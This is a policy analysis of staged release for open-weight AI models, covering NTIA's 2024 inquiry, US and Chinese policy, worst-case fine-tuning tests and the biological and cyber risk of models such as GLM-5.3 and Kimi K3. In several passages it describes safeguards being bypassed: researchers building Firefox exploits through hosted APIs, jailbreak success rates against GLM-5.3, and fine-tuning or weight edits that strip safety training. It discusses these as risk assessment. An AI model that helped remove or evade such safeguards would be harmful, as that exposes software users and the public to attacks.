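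Meta used to be the most prominent company on this side of the debate. It told NTIA in 2024 that widely available American open models served the national interest. When Meta released Llama 3.1 that July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended publishing weights in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that Meta should not have to depend on a competitor's closed system, and that releasing weights did not undercut its revenue because it did not sell access to models. He also expected open models to be safer because more people could examine them, and doubted that American companies could keep closed models from foreign spies.

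A year later, in a letter about "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Ghaffary reported that by July 2026 Meta had started to focus more on closed models that customers would pay for. One of the main arguments in the 2024 essay therefore no longer holds.

Meta nevertheless signed the July letter nine days after that report. Tom's Hardware observed that none of the first 25 signers sold access to a closed frontier model, though Meta was evidently preparing to. OpenAI, which does sell such access, signed later, and by 2 August the list had grown to 235 companies, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Google also signed, but Anthropic did not. Companies can sign such a letter to keep the freedom to publish weights even if they don't intend to publish those of their best models.

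### The NTIA inquiry

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. These are large, general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024 and received more than 300.

Commenters generally agreed that marginal risk was the right measure, and NTIA adopted a strict version of it. NTIA counted a risk from open weights only if it was greater than the risk from closed weights, other technologies and smaller AI models. Future releases also had to add to the risk from models already public. NTIA admitted that current evidence made such risks hard to assess.

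In its July 2024 report, NTIA compared three approaches: restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. It listed mandatory staged release as one possible restriction, alongside bans, export controls and licences, and cited Barrett's comment. NTIA thought that restrictions in general might keep dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, from some malicious users. It weighed this against slower research, less transparency and the risk of losing talent. It also warned that poorly designed rules would miss real harms, since people create sexual images of children with models far too small to count as dual-use foundation models.

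NTIA did not weigh staged release separately, though many of these drawbacks are much smaller for a temporary delay than for a ban. It did say that targeted restrictions might have smaller drawbacks than broad ones.

A mandatory delay, unlike a voluntary one, could also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Mozilla pointed out that American courts have treated computer code as expression, and suggested that a similar argument could protect the sharing of weights. NTIA noted that the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein disagrees.

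NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time". It recommended that the government instead collect and evaluate evidence, be ready to act, and keep the option of restricting some classes of models later.

NTIA described a weakness in this plan, which is that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction may appear only after a model is released. If people can already download that model, the government can restrict later models but cannot recall that one. A hosted period before the weights are released could provide some of the evidence in time, but NTIA did not recommend requiring one.

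### US policy from 2025

The Biden administration later issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of the weights of powerful closed models but exempted open ones, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order after returning to office in January 2025, and his administration rescinded the rule in May. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models because they help start-ups and researchers and could become global standards. The plan left developers to decide whether and how to release their models.

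In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or prior approval for distributing a model. In August the White House showed companies a framework for the reviews, which would focus on cybersecurity. Three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett that the framework would exempt open-weight models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026).

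Under the exemption, the government can have a closed model examined before release, even though the company could still withdraw it afterwards, while a developer can publish weights, which can't be recalled, without any review. Supporters of staged release would do nearly the opposite. The exemption is easier to defend as long as open models are less capable than the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues report they were. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner defended it by arguing that federal agencies can adapt open models without depending on a single supplier, but also urged the administration to publish which capabilities would trigger federal interest.

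Exempt models might face review later if they make a leap in capability, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites American media. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration had not published the framework by 13 October, so it is unclear how large a leap would trigger review.

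## What a hosted period can reveal, and how long its protection lasts

A simpler version of the earlier calculation counts only the harm, H, that withholding the weights would avert. A hosted period is worth having if p × q × H exceeds the loss from the delay, where p is the chance that the weights are too dangerous to publish and q is the chance that the period reveals this when earlier tests did not. With the same made-up values of 2% for p and 25% for q, H must exceed 200 times that loss.

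Both q and H depend on the length of the hosted period. A longer period gives the developer more chance to notice trouble, but it also gives rivals more time to publish an equal model.

### What a developer can learn from an API

A developer can learn from its API logs what customers use a model for, what kinds of abuse they attempt and how often its filters block those attempts. It may also notice skills in the model that its testers didn't think to look for. Thinking Machines wants a stage of monitored public access partly because misuse that people attempt under supervision may continue once the controls are removed.

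It is harder to tell from the logs what people intend. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on the Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and the researchers used it through several commercial providers, including Z.ai. They described the work as a security exercise but otherwise acted as real attackers would, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. A provider might have found the activity afterwards by searching its logs, but only if it had a reason to search them.

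Logs also contain nothing about what people will do once they have the weights. A developer can't observe private fine-tuning, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the safety training. Someone who plans serious harm therefore has good reason to stay off the API and wait for the weights, especially if the developer has announced a publication date.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Concordia AI and Z.ai, says developers should judge an open model by the capabilities a well-resourced group could get out of it after altering it. Tests that only send requests and read the answers give a lower bound on those capabilities.

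Hosted fine-tuning partly narrows the gap. It is probably most informative about accidents, because customers can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards even with ordinary training data, and the provider can check for this. It is less informative about deliberate misuse, because customers can train only in the ways the service allows, and a careful attacker won't submit incriminating data that the provider may inspect. The service also creates some of the risk it is supposed to measure, since Tse and colleagues note that customers can use fine-tuning APIs to override the safeguards of hosted models.

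### Worst-case fine-tuning tests

Before release, a developer can retrain its own model as an attacker might and measure how dangerous the result is.

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of language models, on 5 August 2025 without first offering the models on its own API. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) lists among the intended users governments and institutions that cannot send their data to an outside cloud service, so an API period would have been of little use to them.

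OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues described the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, using biology problems with web access and exercises from hacking contests. They compared it with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model at the time, and with other open-weight models. The retrained model scored below o3 overall, and OpenAI had already judged o3 below its threshold for high risk. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them substantially.

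*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both already downloadable, did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The case for publishing gpt-oss therefore rested heavily on how little risk it added beyond models already available, and on o3 being a safe baseline.

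Thinking Machines' own staff tested Inkling and Inkling-Small on weapons, hacking and a broad range of other misuse, including harmful requests in 17 languages, some of them with images or audio. Four outside organisations also got early access. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at vulnerable users, FAR.AI at weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research at scheming and sabotage. The company then trained versions that complied with harmful requests and reran the weapons and hacking tests on them. They performed about as well as existing open-weight models, which supported the company's decision to publish at once.

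Thinking Machines' account gives no scores, so readers cannot check the comparison. The company's retraining test was also milder than OpenAI's because it only removed the models' refusals, while OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to get better at the dangerous tasks, as a determined attacker might.

Both companies could test only the methods they had at the time. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

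Even so, a worst-case test addresses the main danger of open weights far more directly than API logs do. A developer that has done one well should expect a lower q from the hosted period that follows. That period would then mostly reveal uses nobody planned for and unexpected abilities that appear when customers connect the model to their own tools.

### Biological risk

H could be largest in biology, because a single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023), Gopal and colleagues had hackathon participants pose as people who wanted to obtain and release a pandemic virus. The participants put openly malicious requests to two copies of Meta's Llama 2, one as published and one altered so that it no longer refused. The published copy usually declined, while the altered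 copy gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed.

Critics, among them the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, objected that no comparison group had tried the same task with only the internet. The experiment showed that a model with altered weights will answer, but not that its answers add anything to what a search engine offers. A 2024 RAND Corporation study did include such a comparison. Small teams planned a biological attack using the internet, with or without a language model, and experts found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were.

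Models have improved a great deal since. In 2025, o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, a difficult written test of laboratory virology by Götting and colleagues. Results in the laboratory have been less dramatic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks, half with language models and half with only the internet. About 5% of the group with models and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence, though the group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

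The added danger from a novice using a mid-2025 model therefore looks small. The trial leaves open how much a model helps a trained biologist, and how much later models help anyone. Both would also be hard to learn from an API, since a provider can see the questions but not what happens in the laboratory.

Filtering hazardous text out of the training data is a more promising safeguard. Thinking Machines and Tse and colleagues both cite research in which models trained without hazardous biological texts resisted malicious fine-tuning much better than models patched after training, and did just as well on unrelated tasks. Filtering is not a complete defence, because someone can still supply the missing information later, through a search tool for example. If filtering holds up, though, it lowers p itself.

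### GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had released a month before. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the model could build complete working cyberattacks on its own, an ability they had first seen in Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against the protected Claude models.

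*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview scored 6%, and GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3, scored zero.

Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers fear open ones, but others have found much the same. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 build attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not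 yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project cost more than $100,000. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced nothing.

Supporters of open models mostly replied by pointing to the benefits of openness. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). In the same article, Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, calls preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models. Seger led the 2023 GovAI paper that advised against publishing some of the most capable models. Her two positions are compatible, but they show how much the case for openness depends on the model.

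Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, challenged the estimate of harm. A few weeks after Anthropic's report, he argued that little had visibly changed since GLM-5.3's weights came out. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical software flaws and reported break-ins followed, which some called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step, since the Firefox attack works only if victims visit the attacker's page.

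It is hard to tell how much of October's trouble came from open weights. Closed models find flaws too, and the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000. Open models also help the people who repair software, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. H for GLM-5.3 is probably well above zero but, so far, well short of catastrophe.

GLM-5.3 is also an awkward case for supporters of a hosted period, because it had a short staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and gave it to selected security partners first. A Concordia AI researcher told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay weights. Z.ai planned two weeks of evaluation but published the weights on 25 August, three days early, according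 to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

The danger was visible at the announcement, when Z.ai itself published a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. That was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A higher q would have made no difference here. The release lacked a public statement of which result would have stopped it.

### How long a delay protects

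Closed models already give some warning of what open models will later be able to do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

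AISI considers the network comparison the weaker evidence because it used few networks, none with active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. The estimate covers only hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's own index to estimate GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months.

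During those months, defenders can see what open models will probably be able to do soon and can use the closed models to prepare. They get this time whether or not the open-weight developer hosts its model first, so a hosted period of a few weeks adds little to a warning of several months.

The capability lag does not measure how long a single developer's restraint protects anyone. That depends on when another developer publishes an equally capable model. If one company withholds its weights for six months and a rival publishes an equal model after one, the delay protects people for one month. In 2026 the strongest open-weight model for hacking changed quickly:

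| Model | Weights published | How it compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | The strongest open-weight model AISI had tested by July |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 27 July 2026 | 32% against 24% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 25 August 2026 | Stronger, and the first to build complete attacks about as often as Mythos Preview |
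| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Due in early November 2026 | Possibly stronger, on the company's early figures |

The gaps range from about one month to a little over two. A leading open-weight developer that withheld its weights in 2026 could therefore have expected to protect people for a month or two, unless its rivals also waited. If a model were well ahead of all open rivals, a delay could protect people for several months.

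### What 11 days can teach

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. On 23 July, a week into the hosted period, the British institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which found the model well behind the best closed models. In tests on 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading models averaged 20. On the 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

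Eleven days were enough for two governments to establish roughly how capable the model was, but not for much else. The institutes ran only a selection of tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and CAISI based its overall rating on a single benchmark, which left a wide margin of error. After they published, four days remained for anyone to respond. Moonshot had also announced the weights in advance, so the hosted period was a preview of a planned release.

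A short period is even less suited to catching rare misuse. Suppose a revealing incident occurs on average once every 90 days. The chance of seeing at least one in T days is then 1 − e^(−T/90), or about 11% for 11 days and 63% for 90 days. A developer therefore needs months to get a useful q from customer behaviour, and in 2026 a rival would often have published an equal model by then.

### Chinese developers and Beijing's signals

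Most rivals near the frontier are Chinese, so the value of a delay anywhere depends heavily on what Chinese companies and officials do. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Alibaba's temporary change was most likely commercial, because the company has a large cloud business to support.

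Beijing could stop such releases but so far has not. Webster suggests this is partly because open models win Chinese companies users and goodwill abroad, and partly because officials probably feel they have domestic dissent under control. As a fast follower, China can also expect American developers to run into extraordinary dangers first, which may leave it time to block a release. That reasoning relies on the same months of warning that AISI measured, a period that is getting shorter.

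There are signs that China may adopt stricter rules. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that the legal scholar Chen Bing made in May at a roundtable of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would register basic open models with the authorities, frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and technology central to national security would generally stay closed. By late July, an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea to the public. The Ministry of Commerce has also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

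None of this had become law by August. One Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, since few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale. The $1,000 attacks on Firefox make that less reassuring for hacking, because an attacker can rent access to the model from a company that hosts it. If China required security reviews before publication, other developers' delays would protect people for longer, because fewer equally capable models would appear in the meantime.
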